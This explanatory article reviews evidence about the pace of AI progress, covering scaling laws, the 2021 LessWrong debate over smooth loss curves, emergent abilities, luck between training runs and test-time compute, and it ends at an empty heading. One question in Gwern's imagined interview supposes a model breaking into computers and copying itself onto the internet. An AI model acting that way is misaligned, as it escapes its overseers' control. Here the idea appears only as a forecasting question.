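# What evidence can support claims about the pace of AI progress

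## Kinds of pace claim and the dispute over smooth curves

A pace claim is a statement about how fast the capabilities of artificial intelligence (AI) improve, whether that rate has changed, when AI systems will reach a given level, or what causes the rate. Most pace claims rest on a graph of some measure of AI against time or computing power. The choice of measure matters because the measures that produce the smoothest curves are often the least related to what people want AI to do.

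Developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by having them predict the next piece of a text across an enormous body of writing. As developers use more computing power, a model's average error falls along a smooth and predictable curve. But abilities such as arithmetic, translation or writing working code have seemed to arrive in steps, with one model failing at a task and its successor managing it. Someone with an accurate graph of the error may therefore have little idea what next year's model will be able to do.

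In November 2021, a group of researchers and forecasters argued over how much this gap matters. The models they had in mind are long out of date, but anyone who extrapolates a trend in AI progress still has to take a position on their disagreement.

### From prediction error to task scores

The average error over a whole text is called the loss, measured here in bits per character. If the model gave the character that came next a probability of one half, the error for that character is 1 bit. For a probability of one quarter it is 2 bits, and for a probability *p* it is −log₂ *p*.

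*The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, gives rough figures for how a model's loss falls during training. A model that guesses blindly among the 256 values a byte can take has a loss of 8 bits. Learning the frequencies of letters and spaces lowers the loss to about 5 bits, and learning which words exist lowers it to 3 or 4. The model's sentences start to make sense at around 2 bits. People who predict the same kind of text reach about 0.7. Branwen offers most of these figures as illustrations, not measurements.

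Improvements that a reader would notice at once can be tiny when measured in bits per character. One of the essay's examples is a sentence about Janelle, who ate ice cream because "he" or "she" likes sweet things. A model that picks the pronoun at random has a loss of one bit on that word, while a model that has learned which names go with which pronouns has almost none. The difference is less than 0.02 bits per character when averaged over the sentence's seventy-odd characters, and it would barely show on a graph.

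Perplexity expresses the same quantity on another scale, as 2 raised to the power of the loss in bits. It is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among. On Penn Treebank, a collection of English text long used to compare language models, OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) had a perplexity of 35.7 and its successor GPT-3 (2020) had a perplexity of 20.5. The loss fell from about 5.2 to about 4.4 bits per word.

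A scaling law is a fitted formula for how loss falls as developers add computing power, data or model size. For models of the GPT-3 family Gwern uses

L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

where C is the training compute, the total arithmetic used to train the model, in units of 10¹⁵ operations per second kept up for a day. L is the loss per token, a token being a word or a fragment of one, so its values do not compare with the per-character figures above. GPT-3 took 3,640 of these units, which gives a loss of 1.73. A thousand times more compute would give 1.24. Each tenfold increase takes off about a tenth of whatever loss remains, and the exponent is what people mean when they speak of a "straight line", since the formula plots as one on logarithmic axes.

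A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and a model's result on it is a task score. In Winograd schemas, a well-known benchmark task, the model has to decide what a pronoun refers to, such as "it" in "the trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big". Guessing between the two candidates gets half of such items right, so a score of 50% is no evidence of ability, but a score of 95% is strong evidence. The scaling law has no term for this score, so predicting Winograd accuracy from compute requires a second relation, between loss and score. Most of the 2021 dispute was about what that relation looks like and whether anybody knew it in advance.

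### The line on Penn Treebank

The dispute took place on the forum LessWrong, in the comments on a chat log titled "Yudkowsky and Christiano discuss 'Takeoff Speeds'". Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expected very advanced AI to arrive abruptly. Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI, expected a gradual build-up that would show in investment and economic output before then.

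In the chat, Christiano and Yudkowsky could not agree on what to plot. Christiano asked whether one could compare how good AI systems were in 2021 and 2022 and describe the change as a rate. Yudkowsky replied, "What would even be the Y-axis on that graph?" Christiano suggested tracking how much computing power a fixed task needs as technology improves, or holding investment fixed and looking at the quality of the output, or at revenue. For the board game Go, he suggested the yearly gain in Elo, a rating based on wins and losses. He acknowledged that the hard part might be combining many tasks into a measure that anyone cares about.

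Matthew Barnett, who wrote forecasting questions for the prediction site Metaculus, then posted a graph of the best perplexities on Penn Treebank over time, in which the last dip was GPT-3. Barnett judged that the model did break from the trend, though not shockingly, because ordinary progress would have reached the same score in another one or two years. He measured the jump by the number of years the earlier trend would have needed to cover it, a method forecasters still use. He thought OpenAI had seen an opportunity to put a lot of compute into language models and had gained about two years on everyone else. He also attributed GPT-3's fame to marketing, though he soon withdrew that word.

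Gwern replied that GPT-3's impact had nothing to do with its perplexity on Penn Treebank. He argued that nobody could have predicted from the numbers alone that a model would be useful at 0.80 bits per character, largely useless at 0.90 and a toy at 0.95. Some people at OpenAI may have had faith in scale, he wrote, but in 2015 they could not have said that interesting behaviour would begin at around a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and become impressive at around a hundred billion.

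Gwern put this complaint, which he called the "poverty of extrapolation", as an imaginary interview with the owner of a perplexity graph. At what loss could a model break into computers and copy itself onto the internet? When will models solve Winograd schemas? How many parameters does a model need to begin learning new tasks from a few examples in its prompt: a tenth of a billion, one billion, ten, or a hundred? Models had learned to program at about a hundred billion, so what comes next? Are there more sudden gains beyond that size, or will some persistent weakness, such as reasoning about causes, suddenly disappear at a trillion? How much economic value does lowering the loss by another 0.01 bits add, and how low must it go to support a company worth billions? The graph's owner can't answer any of these questions. He can say how much computing time the next 0.01 bits will take, and where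 the line goes if he extends it. He says that neither he nor anybody else has written down predictions about the rest.

He allowed one exception. If loss ever fell to the human level, that would be meaningful because the model would be predicting text as well as people do. But he thought this result would come too late to be useful and would reveal nothing about the levels in between.

Gwern's essay from the year before had already argued much of this. He wrote that he knew of no one who had predicted quantitatively that GPT-3's abilities would appear where they did, and that he did not know what a further drop in loss of about 30% would add. In a note from December 2020, he remarked that almost no researchers would go on record about what models of one, ten or a hundred trillion parameters would be able to do. The essay also made a point that the later argument mostly passed over. Gwern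 thought that neither the perplexity figures nor the scores on WinoGrande, a large Winograd-type benchmark, suggested what GPT-3 would be like to use, so better task scores would not have closed the gap by themselves.

Disagreement within the community was itself some evidence of the gap between loss and ability. Another post on the forum, *larger language models may disappoint you*, starts from the enthusiasts' argument, whose first step is that loss will keep falling as developers add compute and data. But the post forecast that larger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not, while Gwern expected new abilities from further scaling. People could expect opposite things from the same loss curve, so the curve did not settle which forecast was right.

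### Stacked sigmoids

Gwern's comment also suggested how smooth trends arise. An S-curve, or sigmoid, rises slowly at first, then steeply, and then levels off near a ceiling. A single method often follows this pattern, with early versions that barely work, then a few years of rapid gains, then little further improvement. When many such curves follow one another, each starting as the last one flattens, the total can look like a steady climb. "Progress is made out of stacked sigmoids", he wrote, and if the next one does not appear, progress stops.

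His example was Go. Programs had for years relied on Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by sampling many possible continuations. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, added deep neural networks. The older method had stalled, and in 2021 programs that used it alone still could not challenge human champions. A sceptic could nonetheless draw a line through the Elo ratings of the older programs, find AlphaGo on it, and conclude that nothing unusual had happened. But the line continued because somebody found a new method, and nobody could have predicted that discovery from the line.

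Scott Alexander compared this to the technology industry's profits in his summary of the dispute, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). Personal computers drove growth in the 1990s, then smartphones and online retail took over as computers matured, and total profits kept rising. He thought the observation was good but somewhat beside the point. Specific people deserve credit for each new curve, but Christiano claimed that the total is gradual and predictable, and a total of many overlapping curves can be both.

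In the Yudkowsky and Christiano thread, a commenter called awenonian took the objection further. If the ceiling of AlphaGo's method had nothing to do with the ceiling of the older one, the stronger method should sometimes come first, and the record of past progress should contain many large jumps. If it contains few, the curves are probably not independent. The commenter also suggested a possible reply to this argument. How fast a method improves may depend on outside conditions such as the available compute, so a better method invented early would at first do worse than the method it later replaces.

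Gwern also used the picture in a second sense. In the Go example, each curve represents a method over time, but when he discussed the smoothness of perplexity, each curve represented an ability. He supposed that hundreds or thousands of separate skills each go through a slow start, steep rise and plateau, and that their average appears as a smooth loss. This would explain how the total can be smooth while its parts are jumpy. He described this as his belief and gave no measurements for it.

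Edouard Harris, another commenter, added that any S-curve looks gradual if one measures it at enough points, but developers release models at only a few widely separated sizes. GPT-3, for example, was 117 times larger than GPT-2. An ability can therefore improve gradually with scale and still go from hopeless to respectable between one release and the next, as Harris said arithmetic had done with GPT-3. Much of the thread's disagreement about whether GPT-3 was a discontinuity comes from some people meaning a sudden change in calendar time while others meant a sudden change relative to training compute.

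### The answers from the other side

Yudkowsky adopted Gwern's questions. He suspected a shell game in which someone points to a smooth line, then tells everyone to expect the abilities people worry about to develop smoothly too. Records from a few other planets that had gone through AI development could show where on the line each ability appears, but no such records exist.

Christiano called this "totally bogus". He was willing to use gradual trends to predict the jobs that AI does, the money people pay for it, and scores on any benchmark then in use, rather than offering perplexity as the thing to forecast. Yudkowsky could propose other measures if he thought those were wrong, but if he could propose none, Christiano saw reason for doubt. In a separate reply to Gwern, he wrote that people usually extrapolate performance on the tasks they care about, and that Gwern was attacking a position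 few held. He said GPT-3 had surprised people because pessimists had expected the trends to break and had given weak arguments for it, while graphs of both perplexity and individual tasks showed the trends holding.

Gwern's own essay supports Christiano on this point. In 2020, Gwern looked at the score curves for individual benchmarks and guessed by eye that WinoGrande and many others would be solved by the time models reached ten trillion parameters. This forecast ties task scores to a specific model size, which nearly answers one of the questions he later put to the imaginary graph owner. Because he extrapolated from the scores themselves, it doesn't show that the perplexity line can predict them, but it does show that "no idea" was an overstatement.

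Barnett replied in the Yudkowsky and Christiano thread that researchers study the link between loss and score all the time, and that he would be surprised to find many cases in which a smooth change in loss produced a near-discontinuity in a concrete measure. He granted that arithmetic might be one, but cited a paper on a Google chatbot in which people rated how sensible and how specific its replies were. The ratings fell almost on a straight line when plotted against perplexity. Barnett said that if Yudkowsky and Gwern believed abilities appear suddenly even when loss changes smoothly, they should choose an ability that is easy to measure, predict a jump in it, and offer a bet.

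He also found it suspicious that the smooth quantity was always easy to measure and the jumpy one always hard. He argued that nobody having predicted GPT-3's abilities counted against trend extrapolation only if people who extrapolate trends had tried to predict them and failed, and he knew of no such attempts. And if GPT-3 was significant because the trends had continued, as Gwern said, then the people extrapolating them had been right.

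Barnett's one example of a near-linear link cannot show that the other kind is rare, and a rating of chatbot replies averages over many small skills, so one would expect it to move smoothly. His challenge is stronger than his example. A claim that abilities will jump, with no ability named, fits any later record, because anyone who searches enough measures afterwards will find a jump somewhere. Harris answered the point about missing attempts by arguing that predicting what a model of a given size can do would be worth a fortune, so if nobody was doing it, it was probably too hard. He added that OpenAI had in a sense made such a prediction by betting heavily, and successfully, that scale would bring large gains overall.

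Yudkowsky did not name a jump when asked to, saying that the milestones that matter are hard to define even afterwards and much harder to identify in advance. He could say that GPT-3 had begun to be useful through prompting alone, without retraining, but nobody could have settled a bet on that statement. He compared the graphs to a forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who correctly predicted roughly when ten-million-dollar supercomputers would reach a certain speed. That forecast didn't help anyone predict when AI would match humans, because nobody knew how computing speed was connected to human-level AI. Yudkowsky and Christiano eventually found one disagreement they could state in numbers, about the date by which an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

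Perhaps the best defence of smooth lines came from a commenter who conceded nearly all of Gwern's list. Nobody could have used Moore's law, the long trend toward cheaper and denser transistors, to predict at what density the iPhone would appear. But people who trusted the trend knew something important about the future of computing. They knew that more advances were coming and that the next would probably be as surprising as the last.

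Vaniver, another participant, said a line of this kind could forecast an event if a graph of Go programs' Elo ratings over time also had a horizontal line at the level of human professionals. Under the usual Elo formula, a player rated *d* points above an opponent wins with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). If the programs gain 200 points a year, they win 9% of games when they are 400 points below the professionals, 50% two years later, and 91% two years after that. The win rate rises sharply while the rating rises at a constant pace, and anyone with the two lines could have dated the change in advance. Gwern conceded that extrapolation is better justified in Go, since winning games is the actual goal there.

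Nobody knew the perplexity on Penn Treebank at which a model becomes worth paying for. Vaniver argued that without such a threshold, understanding the trend can mislead people into thinking they understand its consequences. When Gwern asked for anyone who had predicted in 2018 how GPT-3 would behave, Barnett named no one and called that "a different and far more specific question" from whether models would reach GPT-3's measured level by about that time. The questions do differ, so his graph supported his judgement that GPT-3 came a year or two early by one measure, but it did not support any claim about which abilities would come with the next gain of that size. Experiments are needed to find out how often task scores track loss closely enough to supply the threshold, and in 2021 both camps were arguing from a handful of cases.

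### Four kinds of pace claim

The participants often failed to address each other's arguments because they were making different kinds of claims, and evidence that settles one kind can be useless for another.

Some pace claims are about rates. For example, Gwern cites an estimate that the cost of reaching a fixed level of AI performance halves every 16 months, which is the kind of measure Christiano had proposed. Supporting such a claim requires results from several dates, obtained under the same conditions, on a scale where a step means the same thing at the bottom as at the top. It doesn't require a theory of what the performance is good for.

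Yudkowsky made a claim about a change of rate when he said in the chat with Christiano that things had felt faster in 2015–2017 than in 2018–2020. He added that if a stern sceptic asked him *what* had been faster, he would have to say he didn't know. Showing a change of rate takes more data than showing a rate, because there must be enough points on either side of the supposed break to distinguish it from ordinary scatter. A change of rate is also easier to produce by accident through the way progress is measured. If researchers switched to a new benchmark or began counting a different set of models around the time the line bends, that switch may have caused the bend.

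Predicting when AI will gain a specific ability requires a rate of progress, a threshold, and some reason to think the rate will last until the threshold is reached. Gwern once estimated when a model would predict text as well as a person does. He guessed that human error was about half of GPT-3's and found from the scaling law that halving the loss would take about 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute. If the compute used in the largest training runs kept doubling every 3.4 months, a run of that size would come in 2027. If it had to wait until the price fell to about a billion dollars, it would come in 2038. Both dates use the same curve, so the eleven-year gap comes entirely from assumptions about money and hardware. Gwern called the extrapolation irresponsible. Text prediction is also the easiest ability to date from a loss curve, because its threshold is itself a loss. For hacking or theorem-proving,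 someone would first have to find out what loss corresponds to the ability.

The last kind of claim is about causes. Christiano argued that AlphaGo leapt ahead because a large, well-funded laboratory had taken over the record in Go from individual programmers, and he inferred that such leaps would become rare once everyone was spending heavily. A graph of Elo against time cannot test this, because money and methods changed together. Testing it would require a graph of Elo against research spending, or a case in which a rich laboratory used the old methods or a lone programmer used the new ones. Christiano said in the same conversation that he did not know in much detail what had happened in Go, and that his account was closer to a prediction.

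## Predicting particular abilities from training scale

The graph owner in Gwern's imaginary interview did not know how loss relates to score. Researchers can estimate this relation if they have a family of models of different sizes. They first fit a curve relating loss to training compute. Then they plot each model's score on a task against its loss and fit a second curve. To forecast a larger model's score, they use the first curve to predict its loss and the second to convert that loss into a score.

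Suppose a model with a loss of 1.93 scores 40% on some task, and a model with ten times the compute and a loss of 1.73 scores 50%. By the scaling law for the GPT-3 family, another tenfold increase in compute should bring the loss to 1.55. A straight line through the two scores, plotted against the logarithm of the loss, then predicts a score of 60%, and so does an S-curve between 0 and 100% through the same points. After five tenfold increases from the second model, the line reaches 100% and the S-curve 88%. The choice of curve therefore hardly affects a forecast for the next model, but it can change the predicted date of mastery by years.

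### Early forecasts

Lukas Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020) applied this method a year before the argument on LessWrong. Finnveden used the eight models in the GPT-3 paper, all tested on the same benchmarks. He plotted their scores against loss rather than size because OpenAI had trained all eight on 300 billion tokens, far more text than is efficient for the small ones. The extra training made the small models unusually good for their size, so a plot against size would have understated what a larger, well-trained model gains. Plotting against loss avoids this problem if two models with the same loss are about equally good at tasks, however they reached it.

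Finnveden rescaled the scores so that 0 meant guessing and 1 meant the best attainable result, and sorted the benchmarks into 11 categories. Most categories improved at similar rates along fairly straight lines, and GPT-3 scored about as well as the trend in the smaller models predicted. On arithmetic and a letter-unscrambling task, however, scores did not improve across the smaller models and then rose steeply. Finnveden thought these were narrow tasks with a trick to them, which a model gets right almost every time once it has learned the trick.

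An apparent acceleration can depend on how benchmarks are averaged. When he averaged over all the benchmarks in the GPT-3 paper, progress sped up sharply at the largest model sizes, but most of the acceleration disappeared when he averaged over categories instead. The paper had ten arithmetic benchmarks, against four or five in a typical category, so a jump in arithmetic alone had looked like a general acceleration.

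Finnveden estimated that models would need at least a thousand times more compute to come close to the maximum on these benchmarks. He thought it more likely than not that 100,000 to a million times more would be enough. His forecast covered a thousandfold range even though he had consistent data from a single developer.

A developer can do better, because it controls how it trains the small models. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts that the company made before GPT-4 had finished training. The first was of its loss on OpenAI's internal code, which was not in the training data. OpenAI fitted the formula

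L(C) = aC^b + c

to models trained by the same methods with up to 10,000 times less compute. Here C is training compute and c is a floor below which the loss cannot fall. The prediction, made shortly after the run began, was very close.

The second forecast was of a task score. HumanEval is a set of programming problems, and a model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. Using models with no more than a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, OpenAI fitted

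−average of log(pass rate) = αC^(−k)

where α and k are positive constants. The logarithm makes slow early progress visible. A rise from 1% to 10% counts as much as a rise from 10% to 100%, although on an ordinary graph of scores the first would look like nothing much. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. It published a graph for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate, and reported that the others went almost as well, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

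This is good evidence that forecasts of task scores can work for a restricted class of tasks. The formula requires a pass rate above zero for every model in the fit, so OpenAI left out any problem that a small model never solved in a large number of attempts. A forecast would be most informative for those problems. OpenAI also noted that performance on an individual problem sometimes gets worse with scale, so the smooth curve describes a group of problems rather than each one.

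The report describes a task on which extrapolation would have failed. In Hindsight Neglect, a model has to judge from the odds whether a bet was worth taking, even though the outcome went the other way. Accuracy had fallen with size among earlier models, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from those models would have predicted a change in the wrong direction.

Outsiders have to guess much of what OpenAI knew, including GPT-4's training compute, which the company did not publish. *Retrospective on 'GPT-4 Predictions' After the Release of GPT-4* reviews its author's own forecast. He assumed that benchmark scores rise in a straight line as loss falls and that GPT-4 would contain no major algorithmic advance. He predicted a score of 79.4% on MMLU, a test of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, when the record was 75.2%. GPT-4 did beat the record, but it scored 86.4%, seven points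 above the forecast and with about a third fewer errors than the forecast implied.

### Sudden gains and all-or-nothing scoring

Finnveden's arithmetic curve was an early example of what researchers later called an emergent ability, on which smaller models score near chance and larger ones score well above it, with no visible build-up. Much of the early evidence came from BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks published in 2022, according to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025). Wei and colleagues gave the phenomenon its usual definition, also in 2022. Another survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), lists multi-step reasoning, translation from a few examples and specialised coding tasks among the reported cases. If such jumps are common and have no precursor, the two-step method fails wherever they occur, because the small models all score at chance and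 there is no trend to extrapolate.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Many benchmarks give credit only if the whole answer is right. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others. It then gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰.

| Accuracy per token | Ten-token answer fully correct | Hundred-token answer fully correct |
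|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | under 0.001% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |

The model's score on the ten-token task climbs from poor to excellent. On the hundred-token task, the model seems to have no ability through the first three rows and then to acquire one, even though its accuracy per token, in the first column, improves steadily throughout. The logarithm of *p*¹⁰ is ten times the logarithm of *p*, which is one reason averaging log pass rates, as OpenAI did, can give a curve smooth enough to extend.

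This explains why a jump on a graph is weak evidence that anything sudden happened inside a model. The jump can still matter, because a user who needs a correct sum or a program that runs gets little from an answer that is 95% right. For that user, the last column is the relevant one. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* asks whether an ability should still be called emergent if it appears suddenly under a strict score and gradually under a finer one. For claims about pace, that depends on what is being claimed. Someone who says that models will soon be useful for a task should look at complete answers. To support the claim that nobody could have seen the change coming, one has to show that it couldn't have been predicted from the finer score either.

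The strict score is still hard to forecast from the finer measure. If a forecaster expects 95% accuracy per token and could be wrong by a point either way, the score on ten-token answers could be anywhere from 54% to 66%. On hundred-token answers it could be anywhere from 0.2% to 1.7%, a factor of eight. These figures also depend heavily on the assumption that errors on different tokens are independent. Real errors tend to cluster, since a model that has misread a question will get much of the answer wrong.

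Scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to predict for a different reason. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer and colleagues traced the difficulty to the probability that models give to the wrong options. A model that gives the right option a probability of 30% will pick it if the other three have 25, 25 and 20%, but not if one of them has 40%. The probability of the right answer may therefore rise smoothly while the score does not, so a forecaster also has to predict how the model will spread its probability over the wrong answers.

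Some jumps remain even under finer scoring. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Schaeffer's own analysis, 8% of the BIG-bench tasks with the sharpest jumps still looked emergent. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) tested the scoring explanation on MMLU and on C-Eval, a similar test in Chinese. It scored checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) by accuracy, by the probability of the correct answer, and by the Brier score. The Brier score adds up the squared gaps between the probabilities a model gives and the truth, so a model that spreads its probability evenly over four options gets 0.75 and a perfect one gets 0. All three measures began to improve only when the loss fell below a certain level.

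Du and colleagues concluded that a tipping point exists whatever the metric, and they proposed defining emergent abilities by loss instead of model size. Their result supplies the kind of threshold the 2021 argument lacked, a loss at which an ability begins. But forecasters can locate the threshold only after some model has crossed it, so for abilities that no model has yet shown, their situation is much as Gwern described it.

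So the scoring rule explains many sudden gains, but not all. Recording the finest measure available, such as probabilities or partial credit, helps in both cases, because a forecaster with only pass-or-fail scores can't tell slow improvement from none.

### Luck between training runs

A scaling graph usually shows one model at each size, but two training runs that differ only in their random seed can produce models with different abilities. The seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, including the model's starting values and the order in which it sees the data.

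Zhao and colleagues trained 200 small models at each of several sizes to add numbers. The training examples had up to 35 digits and the test had 40, so a model needed a method that worked on longer sums. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that did well and one that did badly. As size increased, the share of successful models rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. If the success rate goes from 20 to 40 to 60% over three sizes, a researcher who trains one model at each size is more likely to see two failures and then a success than any other sequence, and this looks like a sudden jump on a graph.

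The models still fell into two groups when the researchers replaced the pass-or-fail score with a finer measure, the model's worst error on any single token. This counts against explaining emergence purely by how tasks are scored. Some models also learned the task well below the size at which most did, which counts against the idea that each ability has one critical size.

Repeating this with large language models would cost far too much. Zhao and colleagues instead took two existing models, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset their last layers to random values and trained each further, 80 times for each mixture of data. When a tenth of the new training data came from MMLU, the smaller model's runs split into two groups, one scoring near 0% and the other at or above the 25% expected from guessing. The larger model's runs all scored roughly 25% or higher. The runs near 0% had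 failed to learn to answer in the required form, so the experiment is better evidence of luck in learning a format than of luck in gaining knowledge. Scoring well on a benchmark requires both, and a graph of scores doesn't show which one was missing.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of luck in language models trained from scratch. The researchers examined Pythia, a family of open models with saved checkpoints, using ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned to continue a repeated sequence, but some of the smaller ones never did. The models that succeeded gained the ability abruptly and at widely varying points in training, with larger models getting there earlier on average. For forecasting, this means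 that the size at which models can do the task depends partly on how long they were trained and partly on chance. The next section covers the researchers' explanation of what happens inside the models.

These models are at least hundreds of times smaller than GPT-3, and the tasks are simple, so the exact proportions may not hold for frontier models. But the studies still show that a good forecast near a threshold should give both the probability that the next model will have the ability and an estimate of how well it will perform if it does.

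Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on examples of one task, may give some warning of an emergent ability. Zhao and colleagues cite Snell and colleagues (2024), who found that such an ability can appear at a smaller scale if researchers fine-tune models on it. That suggests some small models fail because their training text contained too few examples of the task. If a series of small models scores no better than chance on a task, researchers can fine-tune them and see which ones learn it. A success suggests that somewhat larger models could do the task without fine-tuning, though it doesn't show when such models will arrive.

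### How often simple formulas fit

The studies above choose tasks with interesting behaviour, so they can't show how common that behaviour is. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to an earlier project that had reported reliable scaling and looked at all 46 of its tasks one by one. In the best case, a task score *y* follows

y = a·exp(c·x) + b

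where x measures the model's prediction error on held-out text, and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants to fit. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably in this way. On the others, scores fell with scale, rose and then fell, scattered too widely to fit, showed no trend, or jumped.

The same task could also scale differently for different research groups. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that two groups had both used. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, fluctuated in one group's results but followed a clean curve in the other's. One group had offered fewer answer choices, among other differences. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend only in the results that covered a wider range of loss, because the models in the other set were too similar in loss. Some of the 61% that failed to fit may therefore have done so because of the range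 of models or the setup, and the researchers warn that data from two projects may share biases. Still, these were well-known benchmarks under ordinary conditions, and a forecaster who assumes a smooth curve for one of them will be wrong more often than right.

Part of the trouble is that loss depends on the text used to measure it. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text. On CoQA, a conversational question-answering test, one collection seemed to give better scores for a given loss when they measured loss on ordinary web text, but the other did when they measured it on computer code. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) states that loss tracks ability only if developers keep the training data fixed. Models trained on the same data to the same loss tend to have the same abilities, even if they differ in size and design. This relationship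 fails when the data changes, and frontier developers change their data with every generation.

Predictions look better when judged by their average error. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) compares two ways of predicting accuracy on 66 tasks. An S-curve fitted to the loss had a mean absolute error of 3.56%, and a neural network that also used each model's past accuracy and its loss on individual tokens reduced this to 1.99%. These figures are compatible with the 39% because a task on which no model makes progress is easy to predict within a few points, even though it has no useful trend, and because an average over 66 tasks can include a few large misses. The average error indicates how far off a forecast of an ordinary task will typically be, but it is a poor guide to the chance of missing a breakthrough.

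Ruan and colleagues (2024) used existing models from many developers instead of a purpose-built family. They inferred a small number of latent abilities from the models' benchmark results. These are unobserved quantities that are supposed to explain the scores, and the researchers used them instead of compute to predict other results. This approach appeals to outsiders because the models and scores are public. But the models also differ in how developers refined them after the main training, and *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that such refinement can raise scores a good deal without any change in the compute spent on predicting text. It also cites evidence that training on test-like tasks can make scores look more predictable from compute while introducing a difference between older and newer models. A trend in these scores can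 therefore partly reflect developers learning to prepare for the tests.

### Reinforcement learning and compute at run time

This section has so far treated text prediction as the main source of ability. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and the training process rewards good results, and they let finished models use more computation on each question. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this extra computation test-time scaling, which includes generating several answers, thinking for longer, searching through partial solutions and checking the results. A model's loss on ordinary text reflects neither reinforcement learning nor test-time scaling.

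A larger run-time budget can greatly raise a model's success rate without any change to the model or its training compute. If a model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts and a checker can recognise a correct solution, ten independent attempts will solve it 40% of the time and fifty will solve it 92% of the time. A graph that compares single attempts from an older model with fifty attempts from a newer one will show a jump that nobody could have predicted from training scale.

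The first difficulty in extrapolating reinforcement learning results is finding a measure that rises smoothly with training compute. Studies of agents that learn to play games have found that average reward does not. A 2023 study instead measured each agent by the least compute needed to match its performance. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a version of the Elo rating, because its aim is to predict how well an agent will perform. It reports that the best model size and settings followed power laws in training compute. An agent trained using these power laws set a record of 54.0% on Craftax, a difficult game environment. This is a practical success, but with small agents in a game. Separate experiments are needed to test whether the same pattern holds when developers apply reinforcement learning to language models.

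Elo ratings also help measure the gains from run-time compute. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) argues that scores on open-ended tasks don't have a stable meaning as compute increases, since ten points near the top may be far harder to gain than ten near the bottom. Ratings based on comparisons between results work better, and repeated independent attempts provide a baseline for them. Suppose one system makes N independent attempts and keeps the best, while another does the same with 10N attempts of the same quality. Each of the 11N attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the second system wins ten times out of eleven. Those odds of ten to one equal exactly 400 Elo points. Repetition therefore gains 400 points for every tenfold increase in compute, whatever the task, and an agent that gains less would use its extra time better by making new independent attempts.

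It is also possible to forecast how results improve with more attempts. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) uses the highest-scoring answers in a small sample to estimate how good the best answer in a larger sample will be. The method predicts the reward that a scoring model assigns and does not yet account for that model's errors, so an answer with a high predicted reward could still be wrong.

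These results make run-time compute easier to analyze than the confusing published scores suggest, but they don't combine into one law covering text prediction, reinforcement learning and run-time compute. Extending an old curve of score against training compute to a current model assumes that the amounts of reinforcement learning and run-time compute stay fixed, and they usually don't.

### How far a forecast can go

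Even loss, the easiest measure to predict, is hard to extrapolate far from small experiments. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues fitted curves to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on a model with 268 million. The result depended heavily on how thoroughly they had searched for good training settings, such as the learning rate. They could see no scaling law when they tried 4 combinations of settings per model size, but with 256 they got an accurate one that held over about one order of magnitude in size.

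Beyond that distance, the forecast depends increasingly on the formula's floor, which is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data. Small models have losses far above the floor, so they provide little information about it. Lourie and colleagues compared two language model designs and found that one was better throughout the range they tested. Extending the curves far enough puts the other design ahead if each curve has its own floor, but not if they share one. OpenAI successfully forecast GPT-4's loss over a much longer distance, after building its training system to behave predictably. This shows what a developer with full control can achieve, but outsiders working from published results shouldn't assume they can forecast as far.

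An outsider can reasonably extend a well-fitted curve for loss on a fixed text to models about ten times larger, if the data and methods stay the same. The developer may be able to extend it to models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times more compute. After loss, the next best thing to predict is an average over many different tasks, because the peculiarities of single tasks partly cancel out, provided that no one category dominates the average as arithmetic did in the GPT-3 data.

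A forecast for a single task needs several models that already score above chance, a fine-grained score and the same test conditions for all of them. Forecasts are safest when they extend no further than the next tenfold increase in compute. On ordinary benchmarks, it is reasonable to expect an average error of 2 to 4 points. For a new frontier model with undisclosed methods, the seven-point miss on MMLU is a better guide to the likely error, though it is only one case, and one where the forecast got the direction of change right.

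If every available model performs at chance on a task, there is no trend to extrapolate, so scaling results can't support a precise date. A forecaster can still fine-tune small models on the task, train several with different seeds, and give a probability that the next model will succeed. The forecast should also state the run-time budget, including the number of attempts allowed. Otherwise, a later success using fifty attempts will seem to refute a prediction about a single attempt.

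## Using knowledge of how models learn

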